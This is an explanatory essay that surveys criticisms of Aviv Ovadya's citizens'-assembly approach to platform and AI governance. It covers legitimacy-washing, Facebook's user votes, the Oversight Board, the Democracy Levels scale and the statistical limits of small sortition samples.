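# Criticisms of Aviv Ovadya's deliberative approach to AI and platform governance

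## What Ovadya proposes, and who has objected

Aviv Ovadya is the founder and chief executive of the AI & Democracy Foundation, a California nonprofit that tries to prepare democratic procedures for decisions about artificial intelligence. Before AI, he worked on social media as the first chief technologist of the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility. His later work developed from two proposals published by Harvard's Belfer Center, one on platform policy and one on ranking. He has also helped companies, including Meta and OpenAI, try out his ideas.

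Ovadya starts by asking who should decide whether Facebook carries political advertising, what YouTube's recommendations favour, and how far a chatbot may go in trying to change a user's mind. Company executives make most of these decisions today, under pressure from governments. Ovadya distrusts both, since executives are accountable for profits and politicians have a stake in the rules that govern political speech. He would give the hardest of these decisions to a deliberative process, in which a group learns about an issue, hears experts and interested parties, discusses it and then decides or recommends. A lottery would pick the group, a method known as sortition, usually with some balancing so that members match the population in traits such as age and region. He mostly works from the model of the citizens' assembly, and he would pay its members for their time.

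### The platform assembly

Ireland used a citizens' assembly to break a political deadlock over abortion, France held one on climate policy after the Yellow Vest protests, and South Korea put a dispute over nuclear power to a similar body. In 2021, Ovadya adapted the procedure for companies in the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy* and called his version a platform assembly. His worked example is political advertising on Facebook in the United States.

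Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, starts the process by giving a fixed lump sum and a remit to an independent organisation with experience of running assemblies. The remit is the question the assembly must answer and the limits on its answer. In this case, the question is what types of political ads Facebook should allow in the country, and with what targeting options.

Before the assembly meets, Zuckerberg commits to how he will respond to its recommendations. He can promise to carry out every recommendation that wins more than a set share of the assembly's vote, such as 70%. He can promise a detailed explanation whenever Facebook declines a recommendation that wins more than a lower share, such as 50%. He can also make both promises. Suppose he does, and a 100-member assembly votes on whether to ban targeting political ads by age. If 75 members support the ban, Facebook must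 impose it. If 60 do, Facebook may refuse but must explain why in detail. If 45 do, Facebook may refuse without explanation. A company that made only the second promise could still reject any recommendation.

The organiser then invites congressional leaders, campaign groups, academics and Facebook's own staff to argue for the policies they prefer. Every Facebook user in the country may enter the lottery, and Ovadya would consider admitting non-users whom the decision affects. The organiser draws about 100 people who together resemble the population. They spend one to three weekends learning about the subject and at least one more deliberating in small groups with trained facilitators. They can call further witnesses, and they write and amend the proposals themselves. The public can watch the hearings with experts, but the small groups meet in private. The members then vote on each proposal,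 and Facebook carries out what it promised. Ovadya thought the process could take under three months for a single issue, depending on its scope. He suggested beginning in one country with one dominant language and working up to global assemblies.

Ovadya preferred assemblies to user referendums and expert panels. Facebook had already held referendums, and hardly anyone voted. It also has an Oversight Board, a panel of experts that rules on disputed posts. Ovadya values the board's independence but describes it as an elite body, better suited to judging cases than to making policy. He says assembly members hear the same experts but have little money or reputation at stake, and the wider public can recognise people like themselves among them. He thinks this gives the assembly its mandate. He suggests companies could use assemblies for their most divisive questions, alongside ordinary law, and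 the Belfer Center paper contains no plan to replace executives with elected ones.

### Ranking that rewards bridging

A year later Ovadya turned to how platforms order what they show people. The large platforms relied heavily on engagement-based ranking, in which software predicts which items a user is most likely to click on, comment on or spend time with, and puts those at the top, because more time on the site usually means more advertising seen. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) argues that the harm extends well beyond the individual user. Attention brings money and power, so a ranking system shapes how journalists and politicians compete for it. If hostility holds attention, the system rewards hostility, and people who need an audience learn to supply it. He concedes that researchers disagree about how much division recommendation systems cause, but his argument assumes only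 that the choice of ranking makes some difference.

Bridging-based ranking moves content up when it bridges a divide. Ovadya illustrates this with a network that has two parties, green and blue. An engagement-based system infers from the behaviour of Igor, a green, that he resembles Alice and Bob, who are also greens, and ranks posts for him accordingly. A bridging-based system puts first the one post that members of both parties liked, although its author was not a green, and puts the most divisive post last. Patterns of reaction can be enough to produce this ranking, so the software need not understand the posts. This matters because platforms' software is often poor at handling the languages spoken where divisive content does the most harm.

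Ovadya believes two popular remedies fail because they do little to change what content producers are rewarded for. A chronological feed removes engagement-based ranking but rewards whoever posts most often. Letting users choose their own ranking system gives them more control over what they see, but a politician who gains from stirring up one faction can still reach it.

Ovadya would also use the assembly to decide how platforms rank posts. Every ordering favours somebody, so he thinks a company has no neutral option. He does not want politicians to choose, because ranking can keep incumbents in office, much as campaign money can. Platforms have profits and political patrons to protect, and both politicians and platforms can co-opt a committee of stakeholders. He prefers a representative sample of the people affected because it has no comparable interest in the answer. He accepts that such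 a sample might hear the case for bridging and reject it.

Ovadya wants platforms to make bridging their default now, before the assembly gives its verdict, arguing that nobody voted for engagement-based ranking either. He also advises governments that write ranking rules into law to require bridging. The assembly could later keep or replace a default that others had chosen.

### From platforms to AI

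Ovadya's *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, published in the *Journal of Democracy* in October 2023, extends his argument to the companies that build AI systems. He fears two outcomes: a few corporations or authoritarian states control extremely powerful systems, or everybody has such systems and nobody can stop their misuse. He considers existing democratic institutions too slow and too national to avoid both, so he wants rapid investment in new ones.

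The core is still a group drawn by lottery, now of 40 to 800 people, who often give 40 hours or more. Ovadya adds AI tools that translate, summarise, look for points of agreement and take over some of a facilitator's work. He also relies on specialist organisations that run deliberations for whoever commissions them, an arrangement he calls democracy-as-a-service. A company such as OpenAI or Google might convene a deliberation every quarter to revise the principles its models follow. This bears on alignment, the problem of making an AI system act according to chosen principles, and particularly on who chooses them. He also imagines the United Nations convening deliberations on global rules, for example on AI and biological weapons. By then Meta had run pilots. Ovadya had helped set up Twitter's, which stalled when the company changed hands in 2022. He disclosed in the article that he was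 advising OpenAI on a grant programme for democratic experiments.

A company that surveys a few hundred people and a company that binds itself to their verdict can both say they have consulted the public. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) offer a scale for telling them apart in *Democratic AI is Possible*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main academic meetings. Two of the paper's fourteen authors worked at Meta's AI research lab. The scale measures how much power has passed to a democratic system from a unilateral authority, meaning a body that could otherwise make the decision alone. They modelled it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control also passes in stages, from driver to car. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

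| Level | What the democratic system does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone | The company writes the rules |
| L1 | Informs the decision, when the authority asks and on a remit it picks | An assembly makes recommendations, and the company interprets them when it writes the rules |
| L2 | Specifies the decision, which takes effect by default | The assembly writes the rules; the company can amend or veto them only by a process or criteria it fixed beforehand |
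| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The assembly's rules apply without a veto, unless an agreed procedure finds them unworkable |
| L4 | Starts binding processes automatically when a set condition occurs | A new round of rule-making begins without the company's say-so, for instance when a model is due for deployment |
| L5 | Governs the process itself, through checks and balances | Democratic bodies also decide when rule-making should start and how |

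The step from L1 to L2 may be the largest in practice. At L1 the output can be vague because the company can interpret it however it likes, but at L2 someone must draft text that a company could apply immediately. In Ovadya's 2021 Facebook example, the promise to adopt any recommendation above 70% amounts to L3 for those recommendations. The promise to explain refusals, taken alone, is closer to L1, because nothing takes effect unless the company agrees.

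A company can be at different levels for different decisions. It might let an assembly specify when to release a model, subject to veto (L2), and put the principles used in training under a standing system (L4). It can also bind itself for two years, or until a model passes some test. Ovadya and colleagues do not consider a higher level always better, since a badly run assembly with binding power can commit a company to a bad decision. They therefore pair the levels with questions about the quality of the process, the authority's ability to hand over power, and public trust. Those questions are needed for bodies like Facebook's Oversight Board, whose regular, binding rulings on individual posts are at L4 even though the Board was not designed to represent the public.

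The scale also does not determine which decisions belong to the public. The co-authors think the case for public involvement is strongest when a decision harms or benefits outsiders, those people cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of asking them.

The AI & Democracy Foundation's work in 2026 is mostly preparatory, and none of the projects described here is an assembly with power over an AI company. Its *Frequently asked questions* describe an organisation that advises funders, AI companies and governments and connects them with people who run deliberations, but does not primarily run them itself. Over time, it wants AI companies to make irrevocable commitments under which certain high-stakes decisions would trigger democratic participation, which would be L4 if the outcome were binding. The foundation concedes in the same text that the promise of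 deliberation "outpaces current practice", and it maintains a Democratic Capabilities Gap Map of the missing tools and research. With DemocracyNext, another organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, it organises a network of people who build or study technology for deliberation. The foundation says its other projects include work under Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, on using deliberation to help define formal safety requirements for AI.

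### Who has objected

Very little criticism addresses Ovadya directly. Austin Clyde came closest in a February 2022 article for the online magazine Tech Policy Press, which responded to an early version of the bridging proposal. He warned that systems designed to reduce polarisation could hurt democracy. Ovadya cited and replied to the article in the finished report, and thanked Clyde among the people whose feedback and criticism had helped him.

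Other critics object to deliberation in general, and their arguments apply to Ovadya because he relies on it. In the opening lines of *AI and Democratic Publics*, the political scientists Farrell and Han (2025) cite his 2023 article as part of a literature with strong and often unstated assumptions about democracy. But among the advocates of deliberation, they give more space to Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who defends government by citizens' assembly, and they object to any model of democracy built on lotteries and reasoned discussion. They want more attention to parties, movements and other lasting groups with interests to defend. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, worries that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern deliberation once AI is part of it.

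The longest list of objections comes from Ovadya and his co-authors. In the 2025 paper they answer a libertarian who thinks people should choose for themselves how to use AI, a sceptic who would leave the matter to government regulation, a defender of shareholders, and someone who fears that assemblies would slow AI development. An appendix adds the objections that non-experts should not make technical decisions, that busy people will not take part, and that democracy involves more than collective decision-making. Ovadya had earlier raised others himself. In 2021 he discussed the problem of members who live under authoritarian governments, and in 2022 he acknowledged that heavy-handed bridging might hamper activism. These lists are useful for finding his replies, but he and his co-authors worded the objections themselves, and an opponent might have put several of them more forcefully.

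## Does company-sponsored deliberation lend companies unearned legitimacy?

Critics of company-run public consultation accuse companies of legitimacy-washing, or democracy-washing, meaning that they use a participatory process to look accountable while keeping control of the decision. They complain that the company chooses the question, pays the organiser, may ignore the answer, and still gains public credit for asking.

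Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* (2023) makes a version of this complaint about OpenAI's grants for public deliberations on the rules AI systems should follow. The article does not mention Ovadya, although he was advising OpenAI on the programme. It asks whether anyone would trust an oil company to fund a process on regulating oil companies. It notes that OpenAI's suggested questions for the deliberations left out the subjects on which the company was most criticised, such as transparency, the copyright of training data and the use of resources. It suggests that the grants may be a new form of lobbying, meant to imply that the industry can regulate itself. It also suggests that experiments on a company's internal affairs would be more credible, for instance on whether to outsource the labelling of toxic content to cheap labour in Kenya.

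Much of this applies to Ovadya's 2021 example of a Facebook assembly on political advertising, in which Mark Zuckerberg chooses the question and pays for the process. Whether he can ignore the assembly's answer depends on which promise he makes. Even if he makes the stronger one, to adopt whatever wins 70% of the vote, he still picks the percentage.

Ovadya openly cites public credit as a reason for companies to take part. In his 2021 paper for the Belfer Center, he points out that chief executives often do not want responsibility for divisive policies, and that an assembly can give them a "people's mandate". In 2025 Ovadya and colleagues argued that democratic processes cost a company much less than complying with regulation after the fact, a forced reorganisation under antitrust law, or the loss of public trust. Their checklist for companies deciding how much power to hand over lists the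 chance of less criticism, and says that moving early can speed up "preferential regulatory outcomes". They use these points to persuade companies to give up real power, but critics could also cite them to argue that companies want protection from regulators.

### Facebook's user votes

Facebook held three votes on its own rules between 2009 and 2012. In February 2009, it changed its terms so it could keep using people's information for advertising after they left the site. Users and privacy groups protested, and Facebook backed down and promised users a say. *A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, reconstructs the procedure. Facebook published a draft policy and invited comments. If more than 7,000 users commented, it held a seven-day vote. The result bound the company only if 30% of the users who had logged on in the previous thirty days voted. Three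 of the twelve drafts went to a vote, including the first, for which Facebook skipped the comment stage.

| Vote | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 600,000 of 200 million users | 74% for the new documents | Waived the threshold and adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 of more than 900 million | 87% against the changes | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 668,872 of more than 1 billion | 88% against the changes | Adopted them, ending the votes |

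Turnout in Facebook's 2009 governance vote was about a hundredth of what its rule required for a binding result. Voters had backed the text Facebook wanted, and the company decided to treat the result as valid anyway, as the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported that Facebook would consider lowering the threshold, but it was still 30% in 2012, when a binding vote needed some 300 million people. Both votes that year went heavily against Facebook, and this time it applied the rule, so neither was binding. The changes it adopted that December included abolishing the voting system.

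Facebook kept to its published terms. Schrage (2012), the company's vice-president for communications, defended the December decision in *Our Site Governance Vote*, saying that Facebook had told users about the vote by email and in their news feeds and that fewer than 1% had taken part. But in the comments that Engelmann and colleagues collected, some users said they had found the notice in a spam folder or a day after voting closed.

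Facebook waived the threshold for a result it liked and enforced it against results it did not, so the votes never overturned a decision it wanted. Kobie's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that researchers were already calling the first vote "democracy theatre" in April 2009 and said Facebook was using the appearance of user involvement to ward off criticism. The legal scholar Paul Gowder, in *Platform Democracy Now!* (2023), calls the votes an attempt at electoral accountability "or at least sham legitimation" and suggests that the threshold was either irrational or rigged.

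Ovadya reasonably blames the referendum format, since most people had no reason to spend an hour comparing two sets of terms of service. An assembly of 100 paid members has no turnout problem, so a company could not cite low turnout to disregard its decision. The December vote would also have easily exceeded his 70% threshold. But nothing in his example prevents a chief executive from setting the threshold at 90%, or from holding no more assemblies after an unwelcome result.

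Gowder is one of the few writers on this subject to discuss Ovadya by name, and he does so sympathetically. He agrees that handing sensitive decisions to the public can relieve companies of pressure from politicians. He proposes "a kind of constitutional framework" for Ovadya's assemblies, made up of councils at several levels that span many platforms and include workers and non-users. He thinks companies may be unable or unwilling to build these councils alone, and he wants governments to help.

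### The Oversight Board

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, gave more power to the Oversight Board, which issued its first decisions in January 2021. The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding. In the case it published as *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake containing hate speech against refugees. On general policy the Board can only advise, and Ovadya and colleagues place that part of its work at L1. In September 2026, for example, Meta was planning to test Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections, in 16 Latin American countries. The Board, whose advice Meta could reject, saw benefits for free expression but warned against giving up independent fact-checkers, as FinanzNachrichten reported in *Meta: Aufsichtsgremium warnt vor der Abschaffung unabhängiger Faktenchecks* (2026).

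In another chapter of his book, *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point*, Gowder asks what such a board might do for Meta and for everyone else. Facebook had earlier paid him to co-write a report on comparable institutions, which he discloses. He lists six possible functions:

- propaganda, by making Meta look supervised and its decisions look like those of neutral outsiders;
- information, by bringing problems to public notice;
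- correction of individual mistakes;
- constraint, by helping others hold Meta to its own rules;
- reform of the rules themselves;
- inclusion of people whom Meta would otherwise neglect.

He adds a seventh that he thinks suits the Board best, which is to turn hurried responses to emergencies into lasting rules.

Gowder uses "propaganda" neutrally. If politicians falsely accuse Meta of partisan censorship, a board with the public's confidence can help the company apply its rules without giving in. That confidence can also shield executives from pressure they deserve, or delay regulation. Which effect the Board has depends largely on how credible its independence is. Gowder found its funding fairly reassuring, since Meta had put almost $300 million into a trust for the Board. He was less sure about enforcement, which requires that Meta lose more by disobeying the Board than by obeying it.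 He doubted that courts, voters or customers would reliably impose that loss.

The Board's record does not fit the charge of pure propaganda, because the Board can evidently embarrass Meta, which paid for it. Its cases helped to expose cross-check, a programme under which Meta gave special treatment to accounts whose owners could make trouble for it. A journalist also alleged that Meta had lied to the Board about the programme, which led Gowder to doubt that anyone could monitor Meta's compliance well enough. In October 2026 the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a public statement on Meta's handling of the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement, and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere. Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal of content linked to the movement, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*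 (Combs, 2026). But an assembly that meets for a few weekends lacks the Board's standing members, long-term funding and steady supply of cases.

### Consultations on AI

Meta's Community Forums are closer to what Ovadya has in mind. Meta began them with pilots in early 2022, gathering three groups across five countries. Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* reported on the pilots. Its author had cited Ovadya's work that summer in calling for such an experiment, unaware that Meta had already run one. Meta then held forums on bullying and harassment and, later, on generative AI. In October 2023, an observer from Democracy Technologies watched the generative AI forum, in which more than 800 people talked in small groups on an online platform moderated by AI. One group was initially split over AI companions, with one member untroubled as long as users were informed and another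 who found the idea creepy.

Meta's governance director, Broxmeyer (2024), published the results the following April in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*. Broxmeyer said Meta was sharing them so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit, and promised a similar forum in several more countries. Ovadya and colleagues rate the forums L1, because they only inform Meta's policies and products.

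For its Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose principles for an AI system and vote on one another's. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one of them to train a model it released to the public. Ovadya and colleagues say the project arguably reached L1 and could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject what the public wrote. Without such criteria, outsiders cannot judge whether using one principle in the released model was a fair outcome or a token gesture.

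OpenAI paid others to experiment with deliberation. In its call for grant applications, it described the deliberations as a complement to government regulation and said that later efforts might "more directly inform decisions". The grants were L1 at most, since they bound OpenAI to nothing. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, contrasts OpenAI's democratic commitments with its $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. The contract shows how much of what OpenAI decides lay outside the grants, though it isn't evidence that they were insincere.

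All three companies chose when to consult and what to do with the answers. It is harder to establish how much credit they got for consulting. The critics do not measure whether the public trusts the companies more as a result. The headlines were flattering (Ovadya's own 2023 *Wired* article on the forums was titled "Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance"), but they are weak evidence of increased trust.

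### Promises, contractors and labels

Ovadya's main protection against washing is a commitment made in advance. The Democratic System Card, a set of questions Ovadya and colleagues wrote for judging a process, can be used to test such a commitment. Its questions include whether the company has committed itself internally, privately and publicly; whether it can bind itself technically and legally; and whether outside organisations are powerful enough to hold it to its promise. Zuckerberg's hypothetical promise does well on the first test if he makes it in public, although Facebook's public commitment in 2009 had an exit written into it. The example doesn't address the other two tests, since it includes no contract that an assembly member could enforce and no penalty for backing out.

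The irrevocable commitments that Ovadya's AI & Democracy Foundation seeks from AI companies would deal with this, but companies might refuse to make them. The foundation's *About* says that the necessary decisions run against the incentives of politicians and corporations, who would have to "give up the possibility of immense power".

His next protection is a neutral organiser. Ovadya and colleagues separate running a process from having power over the decision, partly because an outside provider can help prevent fraud. Meta's forum on generative AI had Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, as partners. Outside organisers help guard against rigged briefings and biased facilitators, but they don't stop a company from choosing a question that avoids its worst problems or from failing to act on the answer. They may also hope for another contract.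 Gowder similarly worries that Oversight Board members might shape their decisions with future jobs in mind.

In a 2021 Belfer Center paper, Ovadya partly addressed the problem of who chooses the question by suggesting that a body like the Oversight Board could pick the issues that go to an assembly. His AI & Democracy Foundation now takes a looser position, under which the remit may come from an outside body, an automatic trigger or whoever commissions the process. None of the nine questions in the foundation's FAQ deals with company funding. Other groups in the field have addressed it. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works with AI labs, says that it relies on philanthropic donations and currently takes no commercial money.

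Ovadya and colleagues designed the Democracy Levels partly to show when organisations claim to be more democratic than they are, and the scale does expose some overstated claims. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), Meta called deliberation a "method of decision-making" well suited to the subject, but its forum decided nothing. Ovadya and his colleagues compare a commissioned deliberation at L1 to a survey or a community engagement exercise, which seems about the right amount of credit. A good survey is still worth having, and Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* argues that deliberation can turn up insights and questions that a company's own teams miss.

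A label is much less useful against a company that is content to stay at L1. If Meta says it is gathering feedback and does so, it has made no false claim. The two co-authors from Meta endorsed an L1 rating of the company's own forums, which was candid but also suggests that the rating does Meta little harm. The co-authors would reply that taking on too much at once can backfire, that organisations need practice, and that a visible gap between ideals and reality has often pushed democracies forward. They also hope that clear milestones will attract rewards such as advance market commitments, in which funders promise to pay for something if it meets a set standard. Until someone offers such a reward, or a regulator or large customer insists on L2, a company has little reason to move up. The foundation that maintains the scale also advises AI companies, so it would be better if outsiders assigned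 the ratings.

### Leaving it to governments or shareholders

A critic might conclude from this that companies should not run democratic processes at all. Ovadya and colleagues consider a critic who points to companies' poor record on the systemic harms they cause and would leave the matter to regulators. The Democracy Technologies author similarly argues that enforceable rules for an industry have to start with a parliament or government.

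The co-authors agree that government action is crucial but think it is not enough. Companies know more about their systems and can act faster than legislators, and AI operates across the borders that limit national laws. Some governments are less democratic than the processes a company might adopt, and politicians may want to keep themselves in power. Companies could also test new procedures that governments later take over. The Belfer Center paper adds that constitutions can bar governments from regulating speech. It accepts that governments could run assemblies to set policy for every platform, but doubts they would have the political will.

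These are good reasons not to rely on governments alone, but they do not answer the fear that a voluntary process will delay or weaken the law. Democracy Technologies notes that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, even as it described its deliberations as no substitute for regulation. The AI & Democracy Foundation has since moved some way towards its critics. Its *Who do you work with and how do you work with them?* (2026) calls governments "natural homes" for deliberative AI governance, because they answer to the public.

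Shareholder-first critics object from the other side, arguing that companies do the most good by maximising profit, so moving power away from shareholders and executives makes society worse off. Ovadya and colleagues trace this view to the economist Milton Friedman. They reply that it works only if companies bear the costs they impose on others, which usually takes government action. They add that shareholder pressure is slow and blunt, and that companies run for profit may leave more and more people with no economic or political influence as AI takes over more of the economy. These replies answer the claim about social benefit but do not settle whether directors could lawfully sign away such a decision, which the System Card leaves for each company to work out.

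They also argue that legitimacy may be profitable, because large customers, regulators and "universal owners" (investors with holdings so broad that harm to the whole economy hurts them too) may come to demand it. This is probably the argument most likely to persuade a board of directors, but it makes the washing problem worse. A company that wants legitimacy for profit will look for the cheapest process that supplies it, which will be L1 if customers and regulators cannot tell L1 from L3.

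## Can a small assembly speak for billions and keep pace with AI?

Ovadya's platform assembly has about 100 members, and he would use similar bodies for companies whose products reach much of the world. Critics can object that 100 people are too few, that the lottery draws on the wrong people, that the process takes too long, or that the members know too little. Researchers who study deliberation have raised the first two objections about citizens' assemblies in general rather than Ovadya's in particular. Ovadya and his co-authors raised the other two themselves.

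### What a sample of 100 can show

If an organiser draws 100 members purely at random, a group that makes up 2% of the population will hold two seats on average. But each seat has a 98% chance of going to someone else, so the chance that the group gets no seats is 0.98 to the power 100, or about 13%. The members' votes are also an imprecise measure of public support. If 70 of the 100 members back a proposal, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about nine points, so support in the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%.

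| Members | Where the number comes from | Margin on a 70% vote | Chance that a 2% group has no seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Median in an OECD database of such bodies | 14 points | 45% |
| 100 | Ovadya's Facebook example | 9 points | 13% |
| 800 | Top of the range in his 2023 article | 3 points | Almost none |

The median comes from *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025), which also reports that three-quarters of the bodies had fewer than 78 members. Robert Dahl, the political scientist who first proposed the idea, imagined perhaps a thousand people deliberating for a year. A wide margin of error does little harm on a yes-or-no question when the public leans heavily one way. It matters more when opinion is close or when members must pick three priorities from a long list.

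Kyle Redman of the newDemocracy Foundation, who later co-wrote the Democracy Levels paper, defended small groups in *How representative is it really?*, a 2023 exchange with the two critics, Spada and Peixoto. He argued that their sample-size calculations assume a public split 50–50, whereas his own assemblies adopt only what 80% of members support. The arithmetic supports him on this point. Even at Ovadya's lower threshold of 70%, a random sample of 100 people from an evenly divided public would pass a proposal about four times in 100,000.

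Spada and Peixoto reply that a supermajority rule favours shallow agreement and the status quo. A proposal that 60% of the public supports would win at least 70 votes in a random assembly of 100 only about one time in forty. In Ovadya's Facebook example, the status quo is whatever policy the company already has, so a high threshold helps protect the public from a false mandate but also makes the company's policy harder to change.

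Their deeper objection is that assembly members, unlike poll respondents, change their minds as they talk, and how they change depends on who is in the room. If the draw leaves out people with an argument that would have persuaded everyone, the rest may agree overwhelmingly on the wrong option, and no voting rule would reveal the mistake. One remedy is to run several independent assemblies on the same question and average the results. That is manageable when members rank a fixed list of options, but hard when each assembly writes its own proposals, as Ovadya's would. Spada and Peixoto knew of nobody who had done it.

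### Who accepts the invitation

Organisers can't get a random sample of the whole population, because most of the people they invite decline. In the OECD database, the median acceptance rate is 4%, and nine-tenths of the cases that report a rate are below 11%. Organisers then apply quotas, but these don't correct for traits they leave out, such as free time, confidence in speaking, or a belief that taking part is worthwhile.

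A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of Facebook's users trust the company, and 6% of them accept the invitation, compared with 2% of the other users. The overall rate is a typical 4%, but three-quarters of the volunteers trust Facebook. If trust is unrelated to age, sex and region, quotas on those traits leave that proportion unchanged. A proposal backed by everyone who trusts Facebook and nobody else would have the support of 50% of users but about 75% of the assembly, enough to clear Ovadya's threshold. Redman's 80% rule would probably block it, but not if the acceptance rates were 7% and 1%. The overall rate would still be 4%, but about seven in eight members would back the proposal. A larger assembly would only repeat the error more reliably. In their paper on the mathematics of sortition, *No Stratification Without Representation*, Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019)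 likewise warned that self-selection invalidates sortition's strong guarantees of representation.

An organiser could add a quota for trust, but the number of combinations of traits soon exceeds the number of seats. Four traits with five groups each, plus gender, produce 1,250 combinations, so an assembly would need 1,250 members to include one person for each.

Redman conceded that acceptance rates of around 5% make it hard to defend the claim that assemblies are representative. He wanted to pay people more, and described a proposed Australian assembly on housing that would give each member A$3,000 for eight weekend meetings. He also thought more people would accept if assemblies had a record of changing policy, and pointed to Ireland, where rates had passed 10%. Spada and Peixoto found less encouraging evidence. In the newer data, two Irish assemblies had rates of 10% and 7.5% and one in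 Belgium had 3%, while Georgia, with almost no experience of assemblies, reached 44%. Making service compulsory may not solve the problem either, since American juries still tend to be whiter, older and better educated than the population.

By the end Redman was calling assemblies "broadly representative – just not statistically representative". Spada and Peixoto propose dropping the claim that assemblies represent the public and defending lotteries on narrower grounds, chiefly that they make it hard for an organised group to fill the seats with its supporters. They cite an online town hall held by the Obama White House, where seven of the ten most popular questions on the budget were about legalising marijuana after a pressure group campaigned for it. Resistance to such campaigns is a good reason for a platform to prefer a lottery to an open consultation, but it supports a more modest claim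 than the "people's mandate" that Ovadya offers chief executives.

Ovadya and his co-authors make similar admissions in an appendix that assesses a hypothetical UK assembly on the risks of AI persuasion. The assembly would have 100 members, 60 hours of deliberation and quotas that include education and home ownership. They accept that many subgroups would have no member, that recruitment may miss people who rarely engage with politics, and that the organisers would shape the agenda at the start. They write that the decisions would reflect the views of the members and "not necessarily the constituent population". They also expect some members to feel short of time and most of the public to know little about the process.

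They are less convincing on what they call the busy lives critique, that people won't give up their time for a job they think belongs to companies or governments. They answer that not everyone has to be interested all the time. That shows an assembly can fill its seats, but the people who fill them may still differ from those who stay at home.

### Members from every country

The sampling problem is worse for a global assembly. A country with 1% of the world's population would have a 37% chance of getting no seat among 100 members drawn at random. Ovadya would start with assemblies in single countries and build up to a global one. In the Q&A attached to his Belfer Center paper, he says that ideally everyone a platform affects, including people who do not use it, would have an equal chance of selection. He accepts that perfect representation is probably unattainable, but notes that some international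 pilots had already included people with poor internet connections and supported others who could not read.

Ovadya offers no general rule for people living under authoritarian governments, because whether they can take part safely varies from case to case. He suggests that a global assembly's verdict might make it harder for a regime to claim that a contrary law serves its people, but does not know how much difference this would make. If organisers have to leave out people who would be in danger, the assembly loses some of the people with the most at stake in rules on censorship and surveillance.

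In *Democracy as Approximation*, Ovadya (2024) defends assemblies more generally, arguing that every form of democracy falls short of an ideal that nobody has the time or money to carry out. Each form uses people's attention differently. A referendum takes a little from everyone, an open consultation takes more from those who care most, and an assembly takes a great deal from a few. He says the main drawback of an assembly is that most people never get the chance to take part, and he suggests combining methods to make up for this. In Oregon, for instance, a small panel of citizens writes a summary of the arguments about a ballot question, which goes to all voters. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfect representation, but a weaker defence of a platform assembly with binding power, because Oregon's voters still make the decision and Facebook's users would not.

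*Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proposes building a global assembly from smaller ones. City assemblies could join to form a national one, and national ones a global one, with each higher body drawing its members from those below. People could also form assemblies around an issue or an identity. The researchers designed lotteries that give everyone signed up an equal chance of reaching the top. In simpler structures, the lotteries also guarantee each lower assembly its proportional share of seats, rounded down, so a country with under 1% of the people has no guaranteed seat in a 100-seat assembly. Self-selection remains because people must still choose to sign up at the bottom. Halpern and colleagues say the most obvious barrier is who would set up, run and pay for the system.

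### Three months and the release cycle

Ovadya estimated that an assembly on a single issue would take under three months, and AI companies now replace their leading models about as quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). It already lists a further version on its product page (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). OpenAI compares its new model with GPT-5.6 Sol in its announcement (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). Sol's model family had been generally available for nearly two months by then (Thurrott, *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*).

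An assembly on whether to release a particular model could easily finish too late. In early April 2026 (the date given in *Behold Mythos!*), Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. It kept the model from everyone else because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient. About two months later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with new safeguards. An assembly that began considering in April whether the public should have such a model might still have been meeting then.

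Assemblies are better suited to setting rules that outlast a single model. An assembly could decide once a year how far chatbots may go in persuading their users, and the company could apply that decision to each release. This approach is also closer to the OECD's advice, which Ovadya quotes, that deliberation works best on dilemmas about values, complex trade-offs and long-term issues.

Ovadya and colleagues take speed into account in their Levels Decision Tool, a list of questions for judging how much power to hand over in a given case. An emergency is a reason to choose a lower level. A tight deadline can count for or against a higher level, because it rules out some complex processes but a company can design a process around it in advance. Fast-changing conditions are also a reason for caution, because the question may be out of date before the assembly answers it. The co-authors think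 repeated or adaptive processes at L4 or L5 may offset this.

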